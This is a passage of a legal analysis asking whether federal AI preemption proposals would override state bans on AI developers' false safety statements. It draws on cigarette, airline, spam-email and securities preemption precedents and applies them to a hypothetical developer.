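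Casarotto's lawyer had also tried a version of the duty reading, suggesting that Montana's notice rule merely illustrated a broader rule that any unexpected term in a standard-form contract must be conspicuous. The Court replied that it would review only the statute before it, and that Montana's highest court had announced no such general rule. This leaves a small opening for California's Supreme Court, which has the last word on California law, to hold that the ban merely declares a duty that every business already has. *Kindred* suggests that federal courts would still look at what the ban does.

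They would see that the state chose a trigger that only AI developers can meet, set its own subjects and penalties, and dropped the requirement that the deception concern consumers. If the ban only repeated existing law, the state would lose little when federal law preempted it. Any obligations it adds to existing law fall on AI developers alone.

The duty reading also has no obvious limit. A requirement to publish a safety framework could count as specifying the duty of reasonable care, and a requirement to report incidents as specifying the duty to warn. Almost every AI law enforces some duty that everybody owes, if the duty is described broadly enough. An exception that wide would leave very little for the clause to preempt, so a court would have a strong reason to reject it.

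A state could make the argument more defensible by limiting it to laws that require nothing beyond what general law already does. The limited argument would probably cover Northmere's marketing claim and possibly the understated test result, but not the testimony. However, a court would then have to sort individual applications of the ban, whereas most of the proposed exceptions depend on whether the *law* or the *requirement* is general.

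### How far each reading goes under the proposals

If a bill exempts "laws of general applicability" without further detail, as the June 2026 draft reportedly did, a court would probably adopt the coverage reading and hold that the exception does not protect the ban. The arbitration cases are the best guide because they interpret an exception that depends on generality, and in both cases that exception did not protect the specific rule. The duty reading is even harder to support under the July FRONTIER Act, because its exception excludes requirements that target AI developers and SB 53's ban applies only to them.

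The duty reading would have been strongest under the abandoned Blackburn–Cruz compromise of 2025, which named deception laws among its examples. Its undue-burden condition would have required a court to compare burdens, and a rule that mostly repeats an existing duty adds only a small one. But the state would first have had to persuade the court that a law limited to one industry can be generally applicable.

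States could avoid much of this difficulty by forbidding any business to make materially false statements about the risk that its products or operations will cause mass casualties. That law would bind chemical plants and nuclear operators as well as AI laboratories, so under the coverage reading it would be general on its face. Adding one or two token industries to an AI law probably would not be enough. In *Miller*, the Court held that a law could reach some organizations that were not insurers and still count as insurance regulation, and a court could likewise hold that a law covering a few token industries still regulates AI.

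## How have courts treated state deception rules for cigarettes and airlines?

A state needs an exception only if the federal preemption clause covers its law. The false-statement provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act restrict what a company says, so a state could argue that a clause about another subject, such as the development of AI models, does not cover them. Courts have heard similar arguments about cigarettes and airlines. Congress barred states from regulating certain subjects in both industries, but states or their residents still sued companies for deceiving customers about those subjects. Courts allowed claims under general deception law against cigarette companies but not against airlines, mainly because Congress worded the two preemption clauses differently.

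### Rose Cipollone's lawsuit

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. She and her husband sued three cigarette manufacturers under New Jersey law for failure to warn, breach of warranty and fraud, among other claims. A jury rejected the fraud claims but awarded her husband $400,000 because one of the companies, Liggett, had broken promises made in its advertising. Their son continued the case after both had died.

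The companies relied on the federal cigarette labeling act, which Congress passed in 1965 to put a health warning on every pack. Its original preemption clause only stopped governments from requiring further health statements. In 1969 Congress wrote a broader one that bars states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of cigarettes that carry the federal warning.

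In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the federal cigarette labeling act did not preempt the main fraud claim, but only four agreed on the reason. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for those four, asked whether the legal duty behind each claim was "based on smoking and health." The duty to put extra warnings in advertisements met that test, so the Court held that claim preempted by six votes to three. The duty not to make false statements of material fact did not meet it, because that duty came from "a more general obligation," the duty not to deceive. Stevens added that Congress had left the FTC free to punish deceptive cigarette advertising. He also reasoned that a ban on fraud could not subject companies to conflicting state standards, because every state would apply the same standard, falsity.

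The other three votes came from justices who thought the clause preempted only statutes and regulations, not common-law damages claims. That reasoning would not help SB 53, which is a statute. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held every claim preempted.

Cipollone's family also argued that the companies' advertising was fraudulent because it "neutralized" the federal warning by playing down the danger of smoking. Stevens rejected this theory, writing that a ban on statements that minimize a health hazard is "merely the converse" of a requirement to warn about it, and that the preemption clause covered prohibitions as well as requirements. The difference between lying about a risk and minimizing it will matter for the AI statutes.

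Both groups of dissenters accused Stevens of choosing how broadly to describe each duty. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that if fraud law enforces a general duty not to deceive, then the duty to warn is a general duty to tell consumers about known risks. Scalia made the opposite complaint, that a fraud claim about the dangers of smoking is obviously based on smoking and health. Stevens conceded that both positions had "some conceptual attraction" but said he was looking for a fair understanding of Congress's purpose, not theoretical elegance. The dispute over the duty and coverage readings of "generally applicable" is the same one, and the Court did not resolve it in principle in 1992 either.

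### Billboards and "light" cigarettes

In January 1999 the Massachusetts attorney general issued tobacco advertising rules under the state's general statute against unfair and deceptive trade practices. One rule prohibited outdoor advertisements within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Another required stores in those areas to place indoor advertisements at least five feet above the floor. The stated aim was to reduce smoking by children.

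In *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal law preempted Massachusetts's limits on where cigarettes could be advertised. The state argued that its concern was children's exposure to advertising, not health, but the Court found the two concerns "intertwined." The state also argued that it was regulating the location of advertisements, not their content. The Court found no such distinction in the federal preemption clause and noted that the rules "expressly target cigarette advertising." All nine justices agreed that states could still limit the size and location of advertisements through zoning laws that treat cigarettes like other products.

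It made no difference that Massachusetts had acted under a deception statute, because the rules themselves did not forbid deception. They applied equally to honest advertisements.

Maine's deception statute fared better in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008). The plaintiffs had smoked Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights for more than 15 years. Philip Morris advertised these cigarettes as "light" and lower in tar and nicotine, which was true when a laboratory machine smoked them in two-second puffs of a fixed size. The plaintiffs alleged that the company knew smokers of light cigarettes cover the filter's ventilation holes with their lips or fingers, take larger or more frequent puffs and hold the smoke in longer, so they inhale as much tar and nicotine as smokers of regular cigarettes.

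The Court ruled for the smokers, five to four. Stevens, now writing for a majority, held that "based on smoking and health" describes the state's rule, not a particular use of it. Maine's statute doesn't mention smoking or health, and it applies to every business in the state. A suit about the health effects of cigarettes therefore still enforces a general duty not to deceive. It also didn't matter that "light" was misleading rather than flatly false.

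Thomas argued in dissent that a verdict for the smokers would make the company describe the health effects of its cigarettes in a particular way, which is a requirement based on smoking and health whatever statute it comes from. He also thought the majority could not reconcile its decision with *Reilly*, because the Massachusetts rules had implemented the same kind of general statute. The majority replied that the Massachusetts case turned on the targeted regulations, not the statute that authorized them.

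The "light" cigarette dispute is a good analogy for some disputes about AI. A developer might truthfully report that its model refused every dangerous request on a safety test while knowing that ordinary users get around the refusals by rewording their requests. Like the machine readings, the score would be accurate but would lead the public to a false conclusion.

### Fares and frequent flyers

Until 1978 a federal agency regulated interstate air fares, and states could enforce their own deception laws against airlines. The Airline Deregulation Act ended most federal control of fares. To keep states from replacing federal controls with their own, Congress barred them from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an airline. It left in place an older savings clause that preserved existing remedies under common law and statute.

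In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted guidelines on airline advertising. Advertised fares had to include all taxes and surcharges, for example, and advertisements had to clearly state restrictions such as advance-purchase requirements. The association claimed that the guidelines created no new law and only explained how existing deception statutes applied to airlines. Seven states warned the airlines that many were not disclosing surcharges, and Texas notified several that it would sue, but the airlines sued first.

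In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), decided three weeks before *Cipollone*, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. It held 5–3, with Justice David Souter not participating, that the federal act preempted enforcement of the fare guidelines. Scalia, writing for the majority, interpreted "relating to" as covering any state enforcement action with "a connection with, or reference to" rates, routes or services. The guidelines referred to fares, and they would also have affected what airlines charged by making cheap fares harder to advertise.

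Texas argued that the act preempted only laws aimed at airlines. Scalia answered that this would create "an utterly irrational loophole," because a state could then use a general statute to do what it could not do through a specific one. He said Congress could have chosen a narrower clause by forbidding states to "regulate" rates, a word that implies a law "specifically directed toward" the subject. The savings clause did not help Texas because it was general and dated from before Congress had preempted anything. Exceptions in an AI statute would be stronger, since Congress would be writing them together with the preemption clause.

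The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995) dealt with a deception statute that had no accompanying guidelines. In 1988 American Airlines added blackout dates to its frequent-flyer program and limited the seats members could get with their credits, and it applied both changes to credits already earned. Members sued in Illinois for breach of contract and violations of the state's consumer fraud act.

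With Scalia not participating, the Court held by seven votes to one that federal law preempted the consumer-fraud claims, even though the Illinois statute, like Maine's, applied to all businesses. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion described the statute as a means to "guide and police the marketing practices of the airlines." Stevens, the only dissenter on those claims, objected that the duty not to deceive falls no more heavily on airlines than on any other business. The contract claims survived by six votes to two because they involved only the airline's "self-imposed undertakings," not state policy.

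The Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023) describes a later case, *Northwest v. Ginsberg*, that limited contract claims against airlines. Northwest had canceled a customer's frequent-flyer status because he complained too often, and he sued under a Minnesota doctrine that reads a promise of good faith into contracts. A unanimous Court held that federal law preempted the suit because Minnesota did not let the parties opt out of the doctrine, so the obligation came from the state rather than the airline.

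SB 53's framework clause does not fit easily into this exception for self-imposed obligations, because the state requires developers to have a frontier AI framework and no developer can opt out of the clause. California could argue that each developer writes its own framework and the clause merely holds the company to its word. A customer whose contract with Northmere promised that the company had completed every test in its framework would be in a much stronger position, because Northmere would have chosen to make that promise.

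The broad airline preemption clause left customers dependent on federal enforcement. Scalia wrote in *Morales* that the airlines did not have "carte blanche to lie," because the Department of Transportation could still act against deceptive advertising. In August 2022, 38 state attorneys general told Congress that the department was not adequately protecting passengers and asked for the power to enforce consumer-protection laws themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service.

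### What decided the cases

| State rule | Written for the industry? | What it forbade | Federal clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey fraud law | No | Lying in cigarette advertisements | Rules "based on smoking and health" | Survived |
| New Jersey duty to warn | No | Advertising cigarettes without adequate warnings | Rules "based on smoking and health" | Fell |
| Massachusetts advertising rules | Yes | Cigarette advertisements near schools and playgrounds | Rules "based on smoking and health" | Fell |
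| Maine deception statute | No | Unfair or deceptive practices | Rules "based on smoking and health" | Survived |
| Attorneys general's fare guidelines | Yes | Advertising fares without set disclosures | Laws "relating to" rates, routes or services | Fell |
| Illinois consumer fraud act | No | Unfair or deceptive practices | Laws "relating to" rates, routes or services | Fell |
| Illinois contract law | No | Breaking an agreement | Laws "relating to" rates, routes or services | Survived |

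Under the cigarette clause, a state rule survived if it was general and forbade deception. The false-statement provisions forbid deception, but the states wrote them for one industry and one subject. No case in the table involves a rule like that under a narrow clause, so both sides can cite the cigarette decisions. In *Altria*, Stevens distinguished the Massachusetts rules from Maine's statute because the Massachusetts rules targeted cigarettes and because they did not prohibit false or misleading statements. A developer would cite the first reason, and a state would cite the second.

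The airline guidelines are the closest match to the false-statement provisions, because they interpreted the duty not to deceive for a single industry. A footnote in *Altria* compares them to the Massachusetts rules and calls them "industry-specific directives" aimed at a subject that Congress had put off limits. This hurts the states because it suggests that such rules are vulnerable under narrow preemption clauses too. Another footnote notes that Maine had issued no special rules for cigarette advertising. The states can answer that the guidelines went well beyond prohibiting lies, because they required airlines to add disclosures to advertisements. The false-statement provisions do not do this, at least on their face.

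The cigarette decisions also support state rules against careless mistakes less clearly than rules against deliberate fraud. The Cipollone family's claim required proof of an intentional lie, and the Maine smokers alleged that Philip Morris had known the truth. SB 53, by contrast, also covers false statements that were honest but unreasonable. Stevens's point about a single standard of falsity is weaker for those statements, because courts in different states could disagree about how much checking a reasonable developer would do.

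*Altria* is a weaker precedent than it was in 2008. The majority relied partly on the presumption against preemption. Thomas argued in dissent that the presumption should not apply to an express preemption clause, and the Court adopted that view in *Franklin*, the Puerto Rico debt case. *Altria*'s holding that "based on" describes the state's rule could still stand, since the Court also relied on the phrase's ordinary meaning.

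### Does the ban regulate how a model is developed?

Because these cases depended so much on small words, the differing accounts of the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act are a problem. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would preempt state laws "on the development of AI models." A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the preempted laws as those "specifically targeting" development. Roll Call quoted the draft itself as covering laws "specifically regulating" development.

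The draft's wording is much narrower than a clause about laws "on" development, which might work like the airline clause and preempt anything with a connection to the subject. The draft uses "regulate," the verb Scalia suggested in *Morales* for a limited clause, and adds "specifically." An ordinary suit under California's Unfair Competition Law over a false safety claim would probably have survived even without the draft's exceptions.

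California would argue that SB 53's ban on false statements does not specifically regulate development either. The ban by itself leaves a developer free to train and test its models however it likes. If Northmere skips two tests, it does not break the ban until it says it ran them. The draft's structure supports this argument. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the section requiring developers to publish frameworks and reports is titled "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence," while the preemption section is about "AI Model Development." Courts often presume that different words in the same bill have different meanings.

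*Cipollone* also helps the state. The cigarette law's preemption clause covered advertising and promotion, so Justice Stevens's opinion for four justices allowed claims that relied solely on the companies' testing or research. By the same reasoning, a clause about companies' testing or research should not cover their statements.

A developer would reply that nearly everything the ban covers is part of development. Managing catastrophic risk means setting thresholds, running tests and building safeguards, and a statement about complying with a framework describes whether the company did those things. The Court in *Reilly* refused to separate children's exposure to advertising from health, or the location of an advertisement from its content, and it might also refuse to separate a safety test from the company's account of it. The ban also gives companies a reason to test more, since they need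 records to justify their assurances.

That last point is the weakest. It resembles the approach Scalia proposed in *Cipollone*, under which courts would ask whether a state law "practically compels" a company to do what Congress barred the state from ordering directly. Only Thomas joined him. The false-statement ban does not compel any test, because a developer can also comply by admitting that it skipped one. If federal law had preempted the duty to publish a framework, the developer could also comply by saying nothing.

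On wording alone, California has the better argument under the June draft, although the sponsors expected the draft to displace both states' frontier laws.

Suppose that Northmere advertised its model as unable to help anyone make a biological weapon. The advertisement would describe a finished product, much as "light" described a cigarette. A rule against lying in it would regulate how the company offers the model to the public, and the June draft left states free to regulate deployment. Northmere's actual marketing claim is harder to classify as deployment because it concerned testing, which is part of development. The understated test result falls between the two, because 14 successes on biological-weapons tasks is a fact about what the model can do, though Northmere learned it from internal testing. The testimony to a legislative committee is the hardest to classify as deployment. It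 concerned a model that Northmere used only inside the company, so the state could not call the ban a rule about offering products and could argue only that talking about development is not development.

These differences might not affect the outcome. Under *Altria*, a court looks at the state's rule rather than each use of it, so it would classify the ban once. The state could punish both the testimony and the advertisement if the court decided that the ban regulates speech, and neither if it decided that the ban regulates risk management in AI laboratories. Under the dissent's approach, a court would judge each suit by its effect. The state might then keep the case about the advertisement but lose the one about the tests, and an Unfair Competition Law suit over the tests could also fail.

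### Is a ban on lying a duty to be transparent?

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 leaves the states less room than the June draft did, because its preemption clause expressly covers "risk transparency," meaning a developer's disclosures about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk. A state would have to argue more narrowly that a transparency rule requires a company to speak, while a ban on false statements only forbids it to lie when it speaks.

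*Cipollone* is the best authority for that argument, because it held that federal law preempted a duty to say more about a risk but not a duty to be truthful about it. According to a footnote in *Altria*, even if the smokers won, Philip Morris could keep calling cigarettes "light" if they really delivered less tar. Similarly, Northmere could publish as much or as little about its tests as it liked, if what it published was accurate.

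The state could also appeal to the clause's purpose. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." The office's summary lists a ban on misrepresentations in outside verifiers' reports but no general ban on false public statements by developers. If the clause covered the state bans on false statements, Congress would have preempted them without enacting an equivalent. Stevens thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that result for cigarettes.

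The developer would first answer with the neutralization claim. SB 53 forbids misleading as well as false statements about catastrophic risk, and the misleading ones will often understate the risk. *Cipollone* treated a ban on minimizing a danger as the reverse side of a duty to warn. Stevens illustrated this with a 1964 FTC statement, under which a company that advertised the pleasures of smoking also had to disclose its "serious risks to life." Similarly, a developer that praised its model's safety might also have to disclose the bad test results to avoid misleading anyone. The ban would then work as a disclosure requirement, at least for companies that had made reassuring statements.

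The approach in *Altria* also works against the states here. Maine's statute survived because it did not mention the subject of the federal clause. Both clauses of SB 53's ban involve catastrophic risk, the risk clause directly and the other through the definition of a framework. A court that looks only at the rule would see that it covers a developer's statements on catastrophic risk, which is very close to the bill's definition of risk transparency.

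Stevens also wrote that because the cigarette act's preemption clause was limited to advertising and promotion, states could still require companies to disclose facts about smoking to a government agency. The July bill's definition has no such limit, so it would cover Northmere's testimony as much as an advertisement.

The states also have an argument from the wording. The cigarette clause covered any "requirement or prohibition," and Stevens relied on the word "prohibition" when he rejected the neutralization claim. The July clause mentions requirements and obligations but not prohibitions. A court would probably not give this difference much weight, since a duty not to lie is an obligation in ordinary English.

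Under the July text, then, a developer would have the stronger case against the false-statement provisions, but a state would have the stronger case if it sued under its general deception statute. The state's position would improve somewhat if its ban covered only false statements, not misleading ones, because a ban on false statements never requires a company to add anything to what it says. But this would leave a serious gap, because a developer could then mislead people with an accurate test score, as Philip Morris allegedly did with its machine readings.

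## What does the federal email law's exception for deception laws show?

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the main federal law on commercial email, preempts most state laws written for such email but lets states ban deception in it. The cigarette and airline statutes had no explicit exception for state bans on deception, so the states had to argue that the preemption clause did not cover their rules. If a federal AI statute had the same structure as the CAN-SPAM Act, California and New York would have a good chance of keeping their false-statement provisions, even though those provisions bind only AI developers.

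### Two exceptions in one statute

By 2003 many states had their own rules on spam. Congress found that law-abiding businesses had trouble knowing which rules applied, because an email address does not show where its owner lives. Section 7707 of title 15 of the U.S. Code therefore preempts state laws that expressly regulate the sending of commercial email. It spares such a law "to the extent that" the law "prohibits falsity or deception in any portion" of a message. A separate paragraph protects state laws "not specific to electronic mail," including contract and tort law, and other state laws to the extent that they relate to fraud or computer crime.

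The protection for laws not specific to email works like an exception for generally applicable laws, such as a consumer-protection statute that binds every business. The exception for falsity or deception protects rules that a state wrote for email alone, because the preemption clause covers only laws that expressly regulate email, and an exception limited to general laws would exempt nothing.

A Senate committee report explained why Congress drew the line there. The federal law preempts state laws that require labels, a set format or particular content, because a sender could not tell which state's version to follow. Bans on deception did not raise that concern because legitimate businesses would avoid deception anyway. The same reasoning applies to AI, since Northmere, the hypothetical developer, does not need to check fifty states' laws to avoid lying about its safety tests.

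The words "to the extent that" also let a court divide a state statute. If Congress used them in an AI law, a court could strike down SB 53's duty to publish a framework as a content requirement and still uphold the ban on false statements in the same section.

### Trivial errors

The email recipient lost in both of the leading federal appeals decisions. In the Fourth Circuit's *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics Inc* (2006), an Oklahoma web-services company complained about eleven emails advertising cruises, alleging that they falsely said it had signed up for the mailing list and that they came from an address the sender no longer used. Its president had refused to use the unsubscribe link and had demanded $6,250 to settle. Oklahoma's statute covered misrepresentations about an email's origin whether or not they were material, and it authorized damages of $25,000 a day.

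The court held that CAN-SPAM preempted claims over immaterial errors. "Falsity" can mean either a mistake or a lie, but Congress had paired it with "deception," a kind of tort, so the court read the exception to cover "traditionally tortious or wrongful conduct." It added that a broader reading would let the strictest state set the standard for the whole country and would defeat the preemption rule.

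The Ninth Circuit adopted this reading in *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009). James Gordon, who made his living suing spammers, sued under Washington's Commercial Electronic Mail Act (CEMA). He objected to sender lines that gave a topic, such as "CriminalJustice," and a domain name belonging to the marketing company, Virtumundo, but not the company's name. Gordon admitted that nobody had misled him and that a public database would have identified the domain's owner. The court concluded that he was complaining about incomplete information, and that a duty to put the company's name in the sender line would be a labeling requirement. States could still "extend traditional tort theories such as claims arising from fraud or deception" to email.

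In both cases the plaintiffs also sued under the state's general consumer-protection act. The Ninth Circuit noted that CAN-SPAM does not generally preempt claims under such acts, because they are not specific to email. But both courts rejected the claims that rested on a breach of the state email law. By the same reasoning, a UCL suit that borrowed its violation from SB 53 would probably be preempted if the SB 53 ban were, while one that proved deception independently would not.

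### Must the state law require fraud?

The two decisions left open whether a state law had to include every element of common-law fraud. Lower courts in California disagreed for a while, according to *CA Appeals Court* (2011) on Eric Goldman's blog. Some held that CAN-SPAM preempted the state's email-deception statute because the statute did not require reliance or damages.

In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), the California Court of Appeal rejected that view. Hypertouch, a small email provider, had sued online marketers whose offers reached consumers through thousands of affiliates. California's statute makes an advertiser liable for deceptive emails that promote its products, even if it neither sent nor knew about them. The trial court had thrown out the case because Hypertouch had no evidence of fraud.

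The appeals court reversed, mostly on the wording of CAN-SPAM. Congress wrote "falsity or deception" in one sentence and "fraud" in the next paragraph, so it presumably meant different things by them. Elsewhere the act ties "deceptive" to the FTC Act, which does not require those elements of fraud. When Congress wrote the exception, several states already had email laws without those elements.

The marketers replied that varying state laws would undermine the national standard. The court answered that reliance and damages depend on who receives an email and how gullible that person is, not on what the email contains. A state that drops those elements therefore changes who can sue without making any new content unlawful. The court held that the exception protects any state law against *material* falsity or deception.

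In *Wagner v. Digital Publishing Corporation* (2014), a federal court in the Northern District of California likewise ruled that a plaintiff did not have to plead reliance or damages. Defense lawyers still dispute the point. In *Emerging Digital Marketing Risks* (2026), Morgan Lewis reads the Fourth and Ninth Circuits as allowing only claims that closely resemble common-law fraud or deceit. The phrase "traditionally tortious" gives that reading some support, but both cases involved trivial or harmless inaccuracies, so the courts did not need to set so strict a limit.

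*Hypertouch*'s one weak point is that it relied partly on the presumption against preemption, which the Supreme Court has since dropped for express preemption clauses. Its stronger argument, based on the contrast between "deception" and "fraud," does not depend on that presumption.

### Sales that did not end

In April 2025 the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Old Navy* created a harder case for the exception. Customers had sued Old Navy over subject lines falsely announcing that a sale was about to end. Old Navy argued that CEMA forbade only subject lines that disguised an advertisement as something else. The court held, five to four, that the act forbids any false or misleading information in a subject line, apart from mere puffery such as "Best Deals of the Year." According to Levine's *Nike, Macy's, and Old Navy Email Lawsuits*, customers have since filed roughly 80 to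 100 class actions, compared with eight in the statute's history before the ruling. A 2026 amendment cut damages from $500 to $100 an email for suits brought from June 11 onward.

Retailers have argued that CAN-SPAM preempts a rule this broad, but federal trial judges in Washington have repeatedly disagreed. In a typical case, *Shahpur v. Ulta Salon, Cosmetics & Fragrance, Inc.*, decided by the Eastern District of Washington in February 2026, one plaintiff had received an email with the subject line "Your $10 off expires Saturday!" and alleged that Ulta extended or repeated such offers. The judge held that a ban on false or misleading subject lines falls within the exception. *Virtumundo* did not control the result because it concerned CEMA's separate rule on sender information.

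Ulta also argued that the plaintiffs had to prove the elements of fraud. The judge replied, as the California court had, that Congress chose not to write "fraud." The ruling did not mention the presumption against preemption, so it is better evidence than *Hypertouch* of what the exception's words mean on their own. It also rejected Ulta's claim of conflict preemption, partly because a state does not frustrate Congress's purpose by doing what Congress expressly allowed. An exception that named deception would give states some protection against the kind of conflict argument that defeated the driver's claim in *Geier*.

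In May 2026 another federal judge ruled the same way in a suit against Skechers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *No Easy Walkaway* (2026). But these are all trial-court rulings, and the *Shahpur* judge only briefly addressed the Ninth Circuit's phrase "traditionally tortious." Ulta sought permission for an immediate appeal. A retailers' brief supporting it, summarized in RILA's *Shahpur v. Ulta Salon, Cosmetics & Fragrance, Inc* (2026), argued that federal law should preempt state email rules that go beyond "narrow fraud-based limits." Law360's *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling* reports that a judge paused two other suits until the Ninth Circuit decides a related appeal involving Aeropostale's operators. If the appeals court takes up preemption there, it could narrow the exception for every state in the circuit, including California.

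### SB 53 and RAISE under the email standard

If Congress copied the email exception into an AI statute, it would exempt state laws from preemption to the extent that they prohibit falsity or deception in a developer's statements. It would no longer matter that SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to AI developers. A court would ask whether their bans on false statements cover anything other than deception.

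The states' strongest argument is that both bans cover only *materially* false or misleading statements, while the Oklahoma statute had no such limit. Washington's statute also has no materiality limit in its text, although the *Brown* court described it as covering facts that residents would depend on in making consumer decisions. A court that wanted to save the AI bans from preemption could give "materially" the meaning it has in deception law.

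The good-faith exemption also helps, since it excuses the honest and reasonable mistakes that worried the Fourth Circuit. California's email statute has no such exemption and only reduces damages for companies that took care, yet it survived preemption. A developer could argue that a careless statement is one of the "inadvertent mistakes" that the Ninth Circuit distinguished from deception. But CAN-SPAM itself forbids misleading subject lines when the sender's knowledge is "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," which is close to a rule against carelessness, and tort law has long recognized negligent misrepresentation.

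Both bans' main weakness is that they require neither reliance nor injury. If the Ninth Circuit adopted Morgan Lewis's reading, both would be at risk of preemption. *Hypertouch* and the Washington rulings support the opposite reading.

The Washington litigation shows that a lack of injury can affect which court hears a case without causing preemption. In one case, a federal judge found that the plaintiff lacked the concrete injury that federal courts require and sent the suit back to state court, according to JD Supra's *Beware of Your Email Marketing Practices* (2026). Another ruling, described in Inside Class Actions' *Washington Anti-Spam Law Decision Addresses Article III Standing in CEMA Cases* (2026), suggests that the violation alone can be enough to meet that requirement. An attorney general suing for penalties in state court would not face the federal injury requirement.

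The word "misleading" also creates some preemption risk. *Virtumundo* held that CAN-SPAM preempted a claim about "non-deceptive statements or omissions." If a state used its ban on misleading statements to punish a developer merely for saying too little, a court could treat the suit as a disguised requirement to disclose certain content. The state would be safer suing only where the omission made a particular statement deceptive.

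New York's position would be less certain than California's because the Fourth and Ninth Circuits' decisions and *Hypertouch* do not bind federal courts in New York.

### Northmere's statements under the exception

Northmere's *marketing claim* that it had run every test its framework requires would easily qualify for the exception. Even a court that required "traditionally tortious" conduct would find that the claim met that standard, whether or not a particular customer could prove a loss.

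The *understated test result* shows why materiality and the exemption matter. Northmere reported that its model had 4 successes on biological-weapons tasks when the true number was 14, an error someone could make by dropping a digit. If the typo had slipped through a sound checking process, the exemption would probably excuse it. In the hypothetical, Northmere had no such excuse, and the difference is large enough to change a reader's view of the danger. The state would be punishing a material falsehood rather than a clerical slip, so the exception should apply.

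Whether an exception would cover the testimony to a legislative committee depends on how closely Congress followed the email model. CAN-SPAM's exception covers deception in a *commercial* message. An AI exception for deception in commercial statements would leave the testimony out, while one for deception in any statement by a developer would include it on its face. Even then, the Ninth Circuit's reading would be an obstacle, because lying to a legislature, though wrong and sometimes criminal, is not a traditional tort against the people who hear it. A court could use the words "to the extent that" to save the ban as it applies to customers and preempt it as it applies to lawmakers.

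### Securities fraud

Congress had already written a similar exception into securities law. The National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 bars states from requiring the registration of many securities, including shares listed on the major exchanges, and from putting conditions on the disclosure documents that companies use to sell them. But section 77r(c) of title 15 lets state securities regulators keep investigating and suing over "fraud or deceit" in connection with securities.

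This arrangement closely resembles what California and New York would want. Federal law controls what a company must disclose, and the states punish lies, including lies in the disclosures. The exception preserves even specialized state laws, such as New York's Martin Act, which applies only to securities fraud. Like RAISE, the Martin Act is in the General Business Law. It lets the attorney general win a civil case without proving intent to deceive.

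However, the securities exception's wording is less helpful than the email law's. "Fraud or deceit" sounds like the common-law torts, so a developer could argue that the same words in a federal AI statute would save only state laws against deliberate lies. The exception also preserves the power of particular officials and does not mention private suits. That limit would matter little to California and New York, because only their attorneys general can seek penalties under the false-statement provisions.

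### Arizona's licensing law

*Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011) shows how the Supreme Court reads an exception that names a kind of law. A federal immigration statute preempts state laws that penalize employers for hiring unauthorized workers, "other than through licensing and similar laws." An Arizona act let courts suspend the business licenses of employers who knowingly hired such workers, and revoke them for a second violation. Business groups argued that the act was an immigration penalty labeled as licensing, because it only took licenses away and did not grant them.

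The Court upheld the act, five to three. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the exception's plain words, reasoning that a law that suspends and revokes licenses is a licensing law in the ordinary sense. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, saw a narrower purpose and would have limited the exception to the licensing of businesses such as labor contractors, because otherwise states could use almost any license to escape the federal rule.

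Arizona's act fell within the exception even though it dealt only with unauthorized workers. As in the email law, the preemption clause covered only laws on that subject, so an exception limited to general laws would have saved no laws. *Whiting* therefore supports a state whose ban is narrow in subject but belongs to the kind of law that Congress named. It gives the states less support on the question of purpose, because Arizona had copied the federal definition of an unauthorized worker and deferred to the federal government on each worker's status, and the Court stressed how closely the act followed federal law.

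If a federal AI statute exempted "state laws that prohibit unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without requiring those laws to be generally applicable, California would cite *Whiting* to argue that a ban on materially false or misleading statements qualifies because it prohibits deception. A developer would answer that the phrase is a term of art for statutes modeled on the FTC Act, which protect consumers in trade. California would have the better argument for Northmere's marketing claim and probably for the test result. The developer's argument is strong for the testimony, because statutes of that kind do not normally cover speech to legislators.

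### Does "generally applicable" cancel the benefit?

Congress came closest to such wording in the abandoned Blackburn–Cruz compromise, which listed deception laws as examples of generally applicable laws. A state could argue that this list would have made every deception law generally applicable, including one for AI developers.

The other examples on the list give that argument some support. Child online safety laws and laws on the use of a person's likeness do not bind everyone in every setting, so "generally applicable" cannot mean that a law must cover all businesses. But both kinds of law can apply to technologies other than AI. The examples fit a narrower meaning, that the law must not be written only for AI, and the false-statement provisions do not meet that requirement.

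The reference to deception laws would still have a purpose if it saved only general ones. In 2025, opponents of the House moratorium argued that its exception might not protect even an ordinary fraud suit over an AI product, and naming deception laws would remove that doubt. A court therefore would not need to extend the reference to SB 53, and it probably would not.

Small changes in drafting would alter the result, as these possible exceptions show:

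| Wording of the exception | Ordinary deception statutes | False-statement provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Generally applicable laws, including laws on unfair or deceptive practices | Saved | Probably preempted |
| Generally applicable consumer-protection and deception laws | Saved | Probably preempted |
| Generally applicable laws; and, in a separate paragraph, laws that prohibit unfair or deceptive practices | Saved | Probably saved for statements to customers; doubtful for testimony |
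| Any law, to the extent that it prohibits falsity or deception in a developer's statements | Saved as to deception | Probably saved; testimony less certain |
| State enforcement against fraud or deceit | Saved at least for deliberate lies | Deliberate lies probably saved; careless ones doubtful |

The second wording could protect fewer state laws than a state's supporters in Congress expect. Courts often read an adjective at the start of a list as describing every item in it, so "generally applicable" would limit the deception laws as well as the consumer-protection laws. CAN-SPAM avoids this problem by putting its protection for general laws in a separate paragraph.

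## Could a state punish false statements about safety rules that federal law imposes?

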